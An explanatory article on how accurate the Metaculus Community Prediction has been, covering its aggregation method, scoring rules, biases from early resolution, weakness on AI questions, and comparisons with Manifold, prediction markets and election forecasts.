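# How accurate is the Metaculus Community Prediction?

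## What is the Community Prediction, and how is its accuracy measured?

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events, such as elections, epidemics and advances in artificial intelligence. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it in 2015. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and publishes most of its forecasts. By 2025 it had collected over ten thousand questions, more than half of which had reached an outcome, according to the revised text of *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), a study of exchange-rate forecasts.

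Metaculus combines its users' forecasts on each question into a single public forecast, called the Community Prediction. Users state their probabilities directly and the site scores their forecasts, unlike in a prediction market, where people trade contracts and the price serves as the forecast.

Metaculus' *FAQ* lists several types of question. A binary question resolves Yes or No. A range question asks for a number or a date, and the forecaster spreads probability over the possible answers by moving sliders. A multiple-choice question offers a fixed list of options whose probabilities sum to 100%. Metaculus also groups related questions, but it computes a separate Community Prediction for each question, so the probabilities in a group need not sum to 100% even when only one outcome can happen.

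Every question has written resolution criteria, and only Metaculus' administrators can resolve it. If they cannot establish what happened, they resolve the question as Ambiguous. They did this for a question on whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022, because they found no clear evidence either way. If the facts are clear but the question was badly specified, they annul it. Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions, so its track record covers only questions with a clear resolution.

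### From many forecasts to one

To compute the Community Prediction, Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user and numbers these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest (n = N). It gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. On a binary question, the Community Prediction is the weighted median, the probability that splits the total weight in half. On a range question, Metaculus uses the same weights to combine the users' distributions into a community distribution.

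With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has a weight of e^10 and the oldest a weight of e^1, a ratio of about 8,100 to 1. Relative weights change more slowly among the newer forecasts. The newest has 1.7 times the weight of the 90th, counting from the oldest, and 19 times the weight of the 50th. The newest 13 forecasts together outweigh the other 87, so if those 13 users agree on a number, the Community Prediction moves to that number regardless of the other forecasts. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √N users (ten, in this case) need to forecast or update to change the Community Prediction substantially. Using a median limits the effect of occasional extreme forecasts, and giving recent forecasts more weight helps the Community Prediction respond to news.

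Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later ones. By default, it excludes bots' forecasts from the Community Prediction. It withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user reaffirms it or has changed that setting.

The Metaculus Prediction was a separate aggregate from the Community Prediction. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* describes its algorithm, which gave more weight to users with better past performance and then extremised the result, pushing the probability towards 0 or 1. Users normally could not see the Metaculus Prediction until a question closed. Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024, and it is now available only in the Aggregation Explorer. Much of the research on Metaculus, including *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*,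 scores the Metaculus Prediction, so the results may not apply to the Community Prediction.

### The scores

The Brier score is the usual measure for binary questions. It equals (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and random probabilities average 0.33.

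The recency weights improve accuracy by this measure. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compares several ways of pooling Metaculus users' forecasts on 899 questions. A plain mean of the probabilities scored 0.138, and a mean with Metaculus' recency weights scored 0.122. Neither is the Community Prediction, which is a median, but stale forecasts are a problem for a median too.

A forecast can change while its question is open, so one question can have many Brier scores. In an example from Metaculus, three users forecast on a five-day question that resolves Yes. Cedar joins on the second day, and Bailey withdraws after the third. The last column adds the Brier score for each day.

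| Day | Alex | Bailey | Cedar | Community Prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | – | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 80% | – | 20% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 80% | – | 20% | 50% | 0.25 |

The time-averaged Brier score is the mean of the last column, 0.182. The score at close is 0.25. For simplicity, the example uses an unweighted median. With the recency weights, Cedar's newer forecast would have about 60% of the weight on the last two days, so the Community Prediction would be 20% and its score at close would be 0.64.

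The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In this form it is never above 0 on a binary question, and higher is better. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident errors. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher. If it does not, the 99.9% forecast scores −6.9 and the 99% forecast scores −4.6. The Brier scores for the same two errors are almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.980. A single overconfident miss can therefore lower an average log score substantially while barely affecting the average Brier score.

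In November 2023 Metaculus introduced two user scores based on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. On a binary question it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is again the probability given to the actual outcome, so a 50% forecast earns 0 and certainty in the correct outcome earns 100. Like the log score, it is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, someone who believes an event has an 80% chance and forecasts 80% gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, for an expected score of about +28. If they forecast 90% instead, they get +85 or −232, and their expected score falls to about +21.

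The Peer score is the average difference between a user's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. The Community Prediction tends to have a positive Peer score, but Metaculus says the same is true of most aggregates, because they are less noisy than the individual forecasts they combine. A positive Peer score means that the Community Prediction beats the typical forecaster, but it is of little use for judging how close the prediction came to the truth.

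For numbers and dates the counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus set out the calculation in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023). They first rescale the question's range to run from 0 to 1. If F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gives to an answer of x or less, and o is the true answer, then

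CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1[o ≤ x])² dx,

where the bracketed term is 1 when o is at or below x and 0 otherwise. In effect this turns the range question into a continuum of binary questions ("will the answer be at most x?") and averages their Brier scores. Lower is better. There is no fixed benchmark like 0.25, however. A flat forecast over the whole range scores 0.083 if the answer falls in the middle and 0.333 if it falls at either end.

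Range questions also have a log score, the logarithm of the probability density at the true answer, which can be above 0. In 2023 a reader misread the log scores on Metaculus' track-record page and concluded that the Community Prediction had done worse than the Metaculus Prediction on range questions about AI. Mühlbacher replied that higher log scores are better on that page, whereas lower is better for Brier scores and CRPS, so the Community Prediction had done better.

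### The track-record page

Metaculus publishes its results on a track-record page. Visitors can choose the aggregate and the scoring rule, and filter questions by topic and resolution date. They can also choose to evaluate forecasts at the time the question resolved, when it closed, at a set interval before resolution, or at "all times", which averages over the whole period the question was open.

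The choice of when to score the prediction changes its Brier score a good deal. For the roughly 1,700 binary questions that had resolved by mid-March 2023, the Community Prediction's Brier score was 0.092 at resolution and 0.126 over all times, according to users who read the figures off the page. The page showed the score at resolution by default.

The Community Prediction's score at resolution can be much better than its time-averaged score. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the Community Prediction stays at 50% for the first 90. Decisive news then moves it to 98%, where it stays for the last ten days before the question resolves Yes. The Brier score at resolution is 0.0004, while the time-averaged score is 0.225. Anyone who consulted the forecast during the first 90 days got nothing better than a coin flip. The time-averaged score is more relevant to someone who looks at an open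 question at an arbitrary time. The score at resolution partly measures how fast the crowd reacts to news that has nearly settled the question.

For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for the Community Prediction and 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction. It doesn't give the time of evaluation or the number of questions, so comparing these scores with the 2023 figures to find a trend would be a mistake.

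The average Brier score also depends on the mix of questions. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says exactly p, the expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Mühlbacher and colleagues use this to show that even an ideally calibrated forecaster does worse than 0.207 on questions with probabilities between 30% and 70%. A low average therefore isn't enough to distinguish skill from easy questions. Accuracy also varies with topic, time horizon and number of forecasters.

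### What a calibration plot can show

The page also has calibration plots. *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) describes how Metaculus made an early one from its better forecasters' predictions on the first 48 questions to resolve. Metaculus sorted the predictions into bins (1–5%, 5–10% and so on) and plotted the fraction of each bin that were on questions that resolved Yes. If predictions are well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal, meaning that about 70% of the events in the 70% bin happen. If the crowd is underconfident, the points lie below the diagonal at the low end and above it at the high end. If they lie below the diagonal throughout, the crowd gives events probabilities that are too high.

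A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. In the set of 899 questions from *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, 36% resolved Yes, so a forecaster who said 36% every time would have had a single point exactly on the diagonal of a calibration plot. Their Brier score would have been 0.230, close to the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

Chance also moves the points. If ten independent events each have a 70% probability, five or fewer of them will happen about 15% of the time. Such plots therefore need intervals, and what counts as a good result depends on their width. Mühlbacher and colleagues drew 50% intervals for the Community Prediction on 64 binary questions about AI and found that about half of the intervals crossed the diagonal. Good calibration would produce roughly that result, but with so few questions they concluded only that the data could not rule out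 good calibration.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) makes a similar-sounding claim, but the evidence it cites doesn't support the claim as stated. The paper uses Metaculus' crowd forecasts as the standard for judging language models. It justifies this with five years of binary questions, citing "roughly half of observed frequencies lying within the 90% credible interval" around the diagonal as evidence of close alignment. With good calibration, about 90% of the points should fall inside such a band. If the plot had 20 independent bins, around 18 would be inside, and chance alone would leave ten or fewer inside less than once in 100,000 attempts. Either the band was really a 50% band, in which case the result is fine, or the calibration was clearly off.

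### Questions that resolve early

The choice of which questions to count also distorts measured accuracy. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. They can resolve Yes as soon as it happens, but usually can't resolve No until the deadline.

Suppose 100 questions open today, each about an event with a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and the crowd correctly forecasts 10% for each. After a year, one event has happened. The other 99 questions are still open, so a dataset of resolved questions excludes them. An analyst who looks at that dataset finds one forecast of 10% and one Yes, and concludes that the crowd's forecast was far too low. After ten years, there will be about ten Yes and 90 No outcomes, and the same forecasts will look well calibrated.

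Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, first demonstrated the effect by simulating 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. This forecaster's probabilities looked too low at each checkpoint before the end of the simulated period, and fell on the diagonal only when every deadline had passed.

Lehmann then analyzed real data from August 2024, covering 435,259 individual forecasts by 12,795 Metaculus users on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had a scheduled resolution date after the data collection. One was the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, which had a deadline in September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of Yes outcomes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points (p < 0.01). Because the data are individual forecasts, this result does not measure the Community Prediction's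 calibration, but any aggregate scored on the same questions is subject to the same bias. The shift is small here because long-dated questions made up under 2% of the events, and it could be larger in a dataset with more of them. The bias can also make a crowd that overestimates how often things happen look more accurate than it is, since the extra Yes outcomes hide part of the error.

The remedy is to leave out every question whose scheduled date has not yet passed, even if it has already resolved. Lehmann notes that Metaculus adjusts its public track record for this bias. Researchers who download the raw forecasts have to adjust for it themselves.

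Metaculus designs its user scores to avoid a related incentive problem. The question "Will a new person land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve early only as Yes. If Metaculus averaged a user's scores only up to the resolution, users could gain by forecasting close to 100% at the start and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore averages up to the scheduled close and counts the time after an early resolution as a score of 0. As a result, even a user who was right from the first day can end up with a small score.

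## How accurate has it been on resolved questions, and where is it weakest?

By April 2023, 1,735 binary questions had resolved, and the Community Prediction's time-averaged Brier score on them was 0.127. Simple rules of thumb do much worse. For example, if s of the n earlier questions in the same categories resolved Yes, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). Keeping that forecast until each question closed would have scored 0.247 on 1,372 questions, hardly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

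A variant of the rule, which starts from the same number and moves in a straight line to the nearer of 0 or 1 by the closing date, scored 0.291. Crowd forecasts also tend to approach 0 or 1 as a deadline nears, so the variant roughly checks whether the Community Prediction's accuracy comes from this drift alone, and apparently it doesn't.

The comparison somewhat favors the Community Prediction, because its score covers 1,735 questions, including those in groups, while the baseline's covers 1,372 questions outside groups. On 1,374 binary questions outside groups that had resolved by mid-March 2023, the Community Prediction averaged 0.151. The baseline, the rule of succession, is also easy to beat. About 34% of the questions outside groups resolved Yes, so a constant forecast of 34% would have scored 0.224. Nobody knew that rate exactly in advance, but the constant forecast is a harder test,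 and the Community Prediction's 0.151 is still about a third lower.

Metaculus' track-record page showed 0.126 on the day the 0.151 figure was calculated. Most of the difference comes from the grouped questions, which seem to be easy. A group might ask, for each of ten candidates, whether that person will win an election. At least nine of the answers will be No, and several of those will be obvious from the start. Based on the April counts, the 360 or so extra questions would have to average about 0.04 to lower the overall average from 0.151 to 0.127. Timing accounts for a smaller part, because the track-record page used every forecast, while the 0.151 figure used about 90 roughly evenly spaced dates per question.

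Accuracy varies widely by category. The average Brier score was 0.037 for the category at the 5th percentile and 0.300 for the one at the 95th. But the typical category had only 27 resolved questions, so some of the worst averages are probably due to bad luck.

The Community Prediction also did worse on questions where it moved a lot during the second half of the question's life (a correlation of 0.26 with the Brier score). A surprising event both moves the forecast and makes earlier forecasts score worse, so the correlation doesn't mean that updating made the forecasts worse. As of 2023, the largest miss at resolution was on whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would default.

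### Long horizons

The next table scores both aggregates at fixed times before resolution, using the binary questions that had resolved by early 2023.

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
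| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

The Community Prediction becomes less accurate as the horizon grows to a year, but is more accurate at three years. This improvement is probably due to the mix of questions rather than the longer horizon, because the three-year row includes only questions that were open at least three years before they resolved. Long-running questions resolve Yes less often, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. On PredictionBook, a hobbyist forecasting site, individual forecasts made more than five years ahead also had a lower average Brier score (0.140) than those made less than a year ahead (0.162).

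The five-year row covers only eight questions, too few to conclude much from. A single forecast of 5% on an event that then happens adds 0.11 to the average Brier score.

Comparing the two aggregates within a row is safer than comparing across rows, because both face the same questions. The Metaculus Prediction's lead grows from 0.005 at resolution to 0.034 one year before. How the forecasts are combined matters little when the outcome is nearly known, but a year out, weighting users by past accuracy and extremising the result seems to have helped considerably. Only the Community Prediction's column is relevant to users today.

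Calibration also gets worse the further away a question's resolution is. In an earlier set of 798 resolved binary questions, the Community Prediction was very well calibrated when resolution was less than a year away. Both at one to two years and beyond two years, events happened less often than the crowd forecast. Early-resolution bias has the opposite effect, so it can't explain this overestimation.

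A plausible cause is that forecasters neglect base rates. Most questions ask whether a specific event will happen, and forecasters may be reluctant to put a plausible-sounding event below 10% when it still has years to occur. Long-range forecasts by individuals on PredictionBook show a similar pattern.

The size of the error is much less certain than its direction. Each question counted in every probability bin its forecast passed through, so the points on the plot are not independent. Few long-range forecasts were high, and beyond two years only two questions ever reached the 90% bin, both briefly and soon after opening. The plots are a reason to lower a long-range forecast somewhat, but they don't reliably show by how much.

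### Questions with few forecasters

Many Metaculus questions attract only a few dozen forecasters, which may make the Community Prediction less accurate. Across 626 binary questions lasting less than a year, each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower a quarter of the way through the question. The 95% interval runs from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher, so it just includes no effect. If the 0.012 estimate is right, going from 8 forecasters to 128 (four doublings) would lower the score by 0.048.

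However, people choose which questions to answer and may prefer easy ones. Tracking the same questions as more people forecast on them avoids this problem. On 163 questions that reached between 32 and 90 forecasters, the Community Prediction averaged 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Most of the improvement came before the tenth forecaster. This comparison probably still exaggerates the value of a bigger crowd, because the later forecasters had seen more news.

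There is little sign that the gains after ten forecasters are small because later users copy the number already on the page. As a question went from 16 forecasters to 32, the median still moved by about 7 percentage points on average, and the spread between users' forecasts hardly changed.

Resampling individual forecasts is another way to hold the question fixed. An analyst takes a question that had at least 150 forecasters in the first quarter of its lifetime, draws five of them at random, computes the Community Prediction those five would have produced, and scores it. Repeating this 5,000 times gives an average score for a crowd of five, and the same can be done for crowds of 10, 20 or 100. On Metaculus data, larger crowds did better on average, and each doubling brought a relative improvement similar to or slightly smaller than the one before.

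Part of this gain comes from stability. If P is the forecast of a randomly drawn crowd and o is the outcome, the expected Brier score is

E[(P − o)²] = (E[P] − o)² + Var(P).

The second term is how much the average score worsens because the forecast depends on which people happen to take part. If the forecasts of small crowds have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this term adds 0.01 to the average score. In the resampled data, the variation in scores between draws fell sharply as the crowd grew to about 30 people, and only slightly after that.

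Resampling has its own confound, recency. A sample of five forecasters will often miss the newest forecasts, which are usually the best informed and which the Community Prediction weights most heavily. On one question, the newest forecasts were the worst, and larger samples scored worse than smaller ones. The method also draws every sample from the same pool of users, but a question that suddenly becomes popular may attract less experienced forecasters.

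These results agree well enough for practical purposes. A Community Prediction from fewer than ten people warrants somewhat less trust, and one from 30 is not much less accurate than one from 100.

### Questions about AI

The Community Prediction's best-documented weakness is on AI questions. In March 2023, the track-record page showed a time-averaged Brier score of 0.237 for its "Artificial intelligence" category, and a user concluded that it performed close to chance. Metaculus staff replied that "near chance" was wrong. They pooled 64 resolved binary questions, with 10,497 forecasts, from four AI categories and found a score of 0.207.

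The staff objected that the 0.237 figure came from only a small subset of the AI questions, which is an exaggeration, since the category held about 46 of the 64. The following month, Metaculus' track-record page listed 0.234 for that category and 0.210 for all 64, which implies that the other 18 averaged about 0.15. The Community Prediction therefore did well on a minority of AI questions and poorly on the rest, so the reported score for AI questions depends on which labels one counts.

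Their other argument was that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. They simulated outcomes for the 64 questions, assuming the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, and it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation shows that the data are compatible with good calibration. That doesn't justify their conclusion that nobody could call the forecasts near chance, because good calibration alone isn't evidence of skill. In the "Artificial intelligence" category, about 36.5% of binary questions resolved Yes. Predicting 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the Community Prediction's 0.237.

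The critic's side also had a weak argument. Forecasting 54.2% on every question that resolves Yes and 45.8% on every question that resolves No gives a Brier score of 0.210, which makes the score sound nearly worthless. But this comparison assumes that every forecast leaned slightly the right way, and no real forecaster does that. A calibrated forecaster who says 70% or 30% on every question also expects to score 0.210, because 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and being right 70% of the time is useful.

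"Near chance" was therefore fair for the single category but too harsh for all 64 questions. In the single category, the Community Prediction also scored worse further from resolution, with 0.198 at resolution, 0.240 six months earlier (21 questions) and 0.254 a year earlier (13 questions). The Metaculus Prediction, which drew on the same users, scored 0.119 six months before resolution and 0.107 a year before. Some users therefore evidently knew more than the median reflected, although these are very few questions.

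The Community Prediction did better on AI questions that asked for a number or a date. Across 88 of these, Metaculus reports a CRPS of 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat distribution over the allowed range. When the staff resampled the questions, the gap disappeared less than 0.1% of the time. A flat distribution is easy to beat, however, because question writers usually leave room on both sides of the plausible answers, so any forecast that puts less weight on the extremes will tend to score better. The Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the Community Prediction, at 0.103. According to the staff, the Community Prediction was already overconfident on the range questions where it did worst, and extremising increased that overconfidence.

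These scores don't show whether forecasters expected AI to progress faster or slower than it did. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker, examined this using a cash-prize tournament it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. The review scored the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed, so it is only indirect evidence about the Community Prediction.

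The review measured where the true answer to each question fell in the forecast distribution. Over all the questions, the answers fell evenly across the percentiles, as they should if forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, but opposite errors on different topics had cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

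Some of those other measures have little to do with AI progress. The computing questions included some about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The benchmark result is more relevant, and it suggests that forecasters were too conservative about AI capabilities.

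Accuracy in the tournament was poor by Metaculus' standards. The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved range questions on the site, where a flat distribution scores 0 and higher is better. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat distribution, meaning they gave the actual result a higher probability. This is not necessarily low, since even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice would beat a flat distribution only two-thirds of the time.

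When a forecast was too optimistic, it was often far too optimistic. The true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, though with well-calibrated forecasts it would fall between them four times as often as below the 10th.

### AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent results are mixed. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) concerned a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. With 15 forecasters, the median was 65.7% and the middle half of the distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%. The result was 40.7%, well below that range, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The median had fallen to 42.4% by the time the question had 22 forecasters.

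A related question was whether an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath before 2026. Metaculus reports that it resolved No. The Community Prediction was 14% when 292 of the eventual 293 users had forecast. That is a good forecast, with a Brier score of 0.02, but it may have come late in the year.

The crowd's forecast was too late on a question about competitive programming. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) had a median of 28 November 2025, but the question resolved on 3 February 2025, about four weeks before the forecast's middle 50% range began. The Community Prediction's Baseline score of 4.2 looks close to chance, but it may understate the forecast's accuracy because the question was due to stay open until the end of 2079 and resolved after 4% of that time. If Metaculus averages this score the way it averages users' scores, the remaining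 96% counts as zeros.

Final forecasts can look much better than they are. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked for the top score on a set of competition mathematics problems by 2025. The final Community Prediction was 0.95 and the result was 0.948. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) resolved Yes with a final forecast of 99.9%. By the end, forecasters could read published scores and company announcements, so neither final forecast shows how well they predicted the result in advance. Metaculus also annulled the part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* that covered FrontierMath's hardest tier for 2026, so that forecast will never be scored.

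Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself over 18 months. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most, and it reached 94% by September. These are different forecasters from the Metaculus crowd, which had been too optimistic about the same benchmark a year earlier. Still, the errors are in the same direction as those Open Philanthropy found for benchmarks, which is a reason to suspect that the Community Prediction also underestimates progress in AI capabilities.

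The most widely followed AI forecasts on the site haven't resolved. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2027 when about 1,670 people had forecast. In 2026 the median was June 2028 and later September 2027. Over the same period, the median for the more demanding question on "general AI" moved from February 2033 to November 2030. Shifts of this size show how uncertain the dates are, but aren't evidence that the crowd is updating badly. If a forecaster updates correctly on a binary question, the squared changes in the probability p should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p). In the second half of the questions' lives, the Community Prediction's squared changes added up to 0.024 on average, while p(1 − p) fell by an average of 0.019, a difference small enough to be chance.

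## Is it more accurate than prediction markets and superforecasters?

There is decent evidence that the Community Prediction has been more accurate than Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money. The evidence is too limited to rank the Community Prediction against real-money markets or superforecasters. Superforecasters are people whom the Good Judgment Project (a research program) or its successor, Good Judgment Inc., identified as exceptionally accurate forecasters.

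Comparing each source's average Brier score doesn't show which is more accurate, because the averages come from different questions. A site can get a better average just by asking more easy questions (will the clear favorite win?) and fewer hard ones (will this share price rise?).

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 20 questions, 0.04 | 80 questions, 0.20 | 0.168 |
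| Site B | 80 questions, 0.06 | 20 questions, 0.22 | 0.092 |

Site A is more accurate on both kinds of question, but Site B has a much better average score because most of its questions are easy. Real question sets can differ this much: in 2025 the crowd's forecast scored 0.17 in one public contest and about 0.07 in another whose questions were mostly easier, according to Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*.

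A fair comparison scores both sources on the same questions with the same resolution criteria, because similarly worded questions can resolve differently. Astral Codex Ten (2023), a blog that runs a yearly forecasting contest, adapted a question from the writer Matt Yglesias on whether Nancy Pelosi would announce plans to retire. She gave up leading the House Democrats but kept her seat. Yglesias counted that as a Yes, but the blog counted it as a No.

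Both forecasts also have to come from the same dates, since a source scored a week later has an extra week of news. The analyst then takes the difference in score on each question. A question that is hard for one source is usually hard for the other, so most of the difficulty cancels out and it takes far fewer questions to detect a real gap. The questions should be reasonably independent of each other, and nobody should choose them based on which source did better.

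### Manifold

The most direct test of the Community Prediction against a market covers 64 binary questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. A Metaculus employee compared the two sites' time-averaged Brier scores, using only the period when each question was open on both. The Community Prediction scored better, with 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107, and was ahead on 48 of the 64 questions.

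The gap is modest, similar to the difference between a forecaster who always gave the right answer 71%, scoring 0.084, and one who always gave it 67%, scoring about 0.107. But it is very unlikely to be due to chance if the questions are independent. A paired t-test gave p = 0.00013, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.012 to 0.034 for the difference. A paired rank test, which a few large misses can't dominate, gave p < 0.00001. The employee also drew 64 questions at random from the set, with repeats allowed, 100,000 times, and the Community Prediction scored better every time. Log scores gave the same result.

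The questions were not really independent, because many concerned the war in Ukraine, where one surprise can change several answers at once. These figures therefore understate the true uncertainty. The bot's operator also chose the questions by personal preference, leaning towards Ukraine and topics of interest to the effective altruism movement. All the questions started on Metaculus, so they suit its users' interests. They were also easier than usual for Metaculus, given that the Community Prediction's time-averaged score across the site was 0.127.

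Metaculus had many more forecasters on these questions on average, so the test can't show which method is better with equal numbers of forecasters. Manifold's prices were jumpier, and some of its markets had gone stale. Traders could have made play money by moving Manifold's prices towards the Community Prediction, but apparently too few did. The employee pointed out that this could change quickly if someone wrote a bot to do it.

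The author's job is a reason for some caution, but the code is public and the bot's operator had picked the questions. The result is good evidence about small Manifold markets of that period, but much weaker evidence about busy real-money markets.

### Studies of several platforms

A larger matched dataset showed no clear winner. *Calibration City*, by the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto, describes a website that at first plotted the calibration of more than 130,000 questions from Manifold, Metaculus and two real-money markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. The developer was reluctant to publish an overall Brier score for each platform because some platforms open dozens of near-identical short-term markets every day, while others ask fewer, longer and more uncertain questions.

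The site's successor, Brier.fyi, groups equivalent questions from different platforms and compares the platforms' scores. Across 931 linked markets, Kalshi ranked first, but by only a few percent. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus did best on scientific topics. The Metaculus forecasts come from its public data feed, so they are presumably the Community Prediction.

Many of the groups contain only two platforms, often Manifold and Metaculus. Unless the scoring corrects for this, a platform compared mostly with a weak one will rank higher than an equally accurate platform compared mostly with a strong one. This could easily produce a lead of a few percent.

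The announcement also mentions a Brier score of 0.09 a month before closing. That is the score for a market 30 percentage points from the correct answer (0.3 squared), and 62% of the markets were within that distance at the time. It isn't the markets' average score, so it can't be compared with the Community Prediction's averages.

Another team matched 43 questions across Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold but withheld the scores while checking the data for errors. The team does not seem to have published any results.

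*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes the biggest study, an analysis of about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and this held broadly across the platforms. But the study didn't match questions between platforms, and two well-calibrated sources can differ a lot in accuracy, so the result doesn't rank them. Metaculus has asked so few questions that it can have supplied only around 1% of the total, so the pooled result is mostly about the markets.

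### Elections

*What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, by firstsigma, compares forecasts of the November 2022 US midterm elections as they stood the day before the vote. It uses a log score rescaled so that 50% on everything earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 10. The Metaculus Prediction came first, followed by FiveThirtyEight, a statistical model that relies heavily on polls. Manifold was about average, and the real-money markets Polymarket and PredictIt did worse.

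The Community Prediction did much worse than the Metaculus Prediction. It gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the Senate, compared with 46% for the Metaculus Prediction and 58% for Manifold. The Democrats kept the Senate, so the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.36 on that question, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Over all the races, it scored about the same as Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site open to anyone. Good Judgment Open beat the real-money markets, so the Community Prediction probably did too, but by a smaller margin than the headline ranking suggests.

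Even the Metaculus Prediction's win is weak evidence, because the races were closely linked. Polls had underestimated Republicans in the two previous elections, and market traders expected them to do so again. They didn't, so every source that had favored Republicans less scored better in many races at once. firstsigma therefore treats the whole election as roughly one data point.

To estimate how much one data point is worth, firstsigma used control of the Senate alone. Start with equal confidence in every source, then multiply the confidence in each by

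(the probability it gave to the Democrats) / (the average probability across sources).

The Metaculus Prediction gave the Democrats a 54% chance, and the average was about 39%, so confidence in it rises by 39%. Confidence in Polymarket falls by 13%, and in PredictIt by 24%. By the same arithmetic, the Community Prediction's 40% would raise confidence in it by only about 3%. firstsigma very roughly estimates that it would take 10 to 50 similar results to reach statistical significance at the 5% level. By comparison, FiveThirtyEight had existed for only eight election cycles.

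Prices in small markets are also noisy. The trader firstsigma, one of the largest on Manifold, held by far the largest position on the Democrats keeping the Senate, and that position moved the price substantially. A separate tournament on Manifold's software, with different users, gave the Republicans a 74% chance of winning the Senate and had the worst score in the comparison.

Studies of later elections compare markets with statistical models or superforecasters and give no score for Metaculus, but they do show how unreliable such rankings can be. In *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) studied three statistical models and one prediction market in the 2024 US elections. They argue that averaging daily Brier scores can reward a flawed model whose forecasts swing towards the eventual result and then predictably swing back.

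For example, suppose a candidate's chance is 60% all along, but a model jumps to 80% for a month for no good reason. If the candidate wins, the model scores 0.04 on those days, while a model that stayed at 60% scores 0.16. If the candidate loses, the first model scores 0.64 and the second 0.36. Over many elections the first model would do worse (0.28 against 0.24 on average), but in a single election it has a 60% chance of scoring better. The Manifold comparison also averages scores over time, but it covers 64 questions, so a lucky swing matters less.

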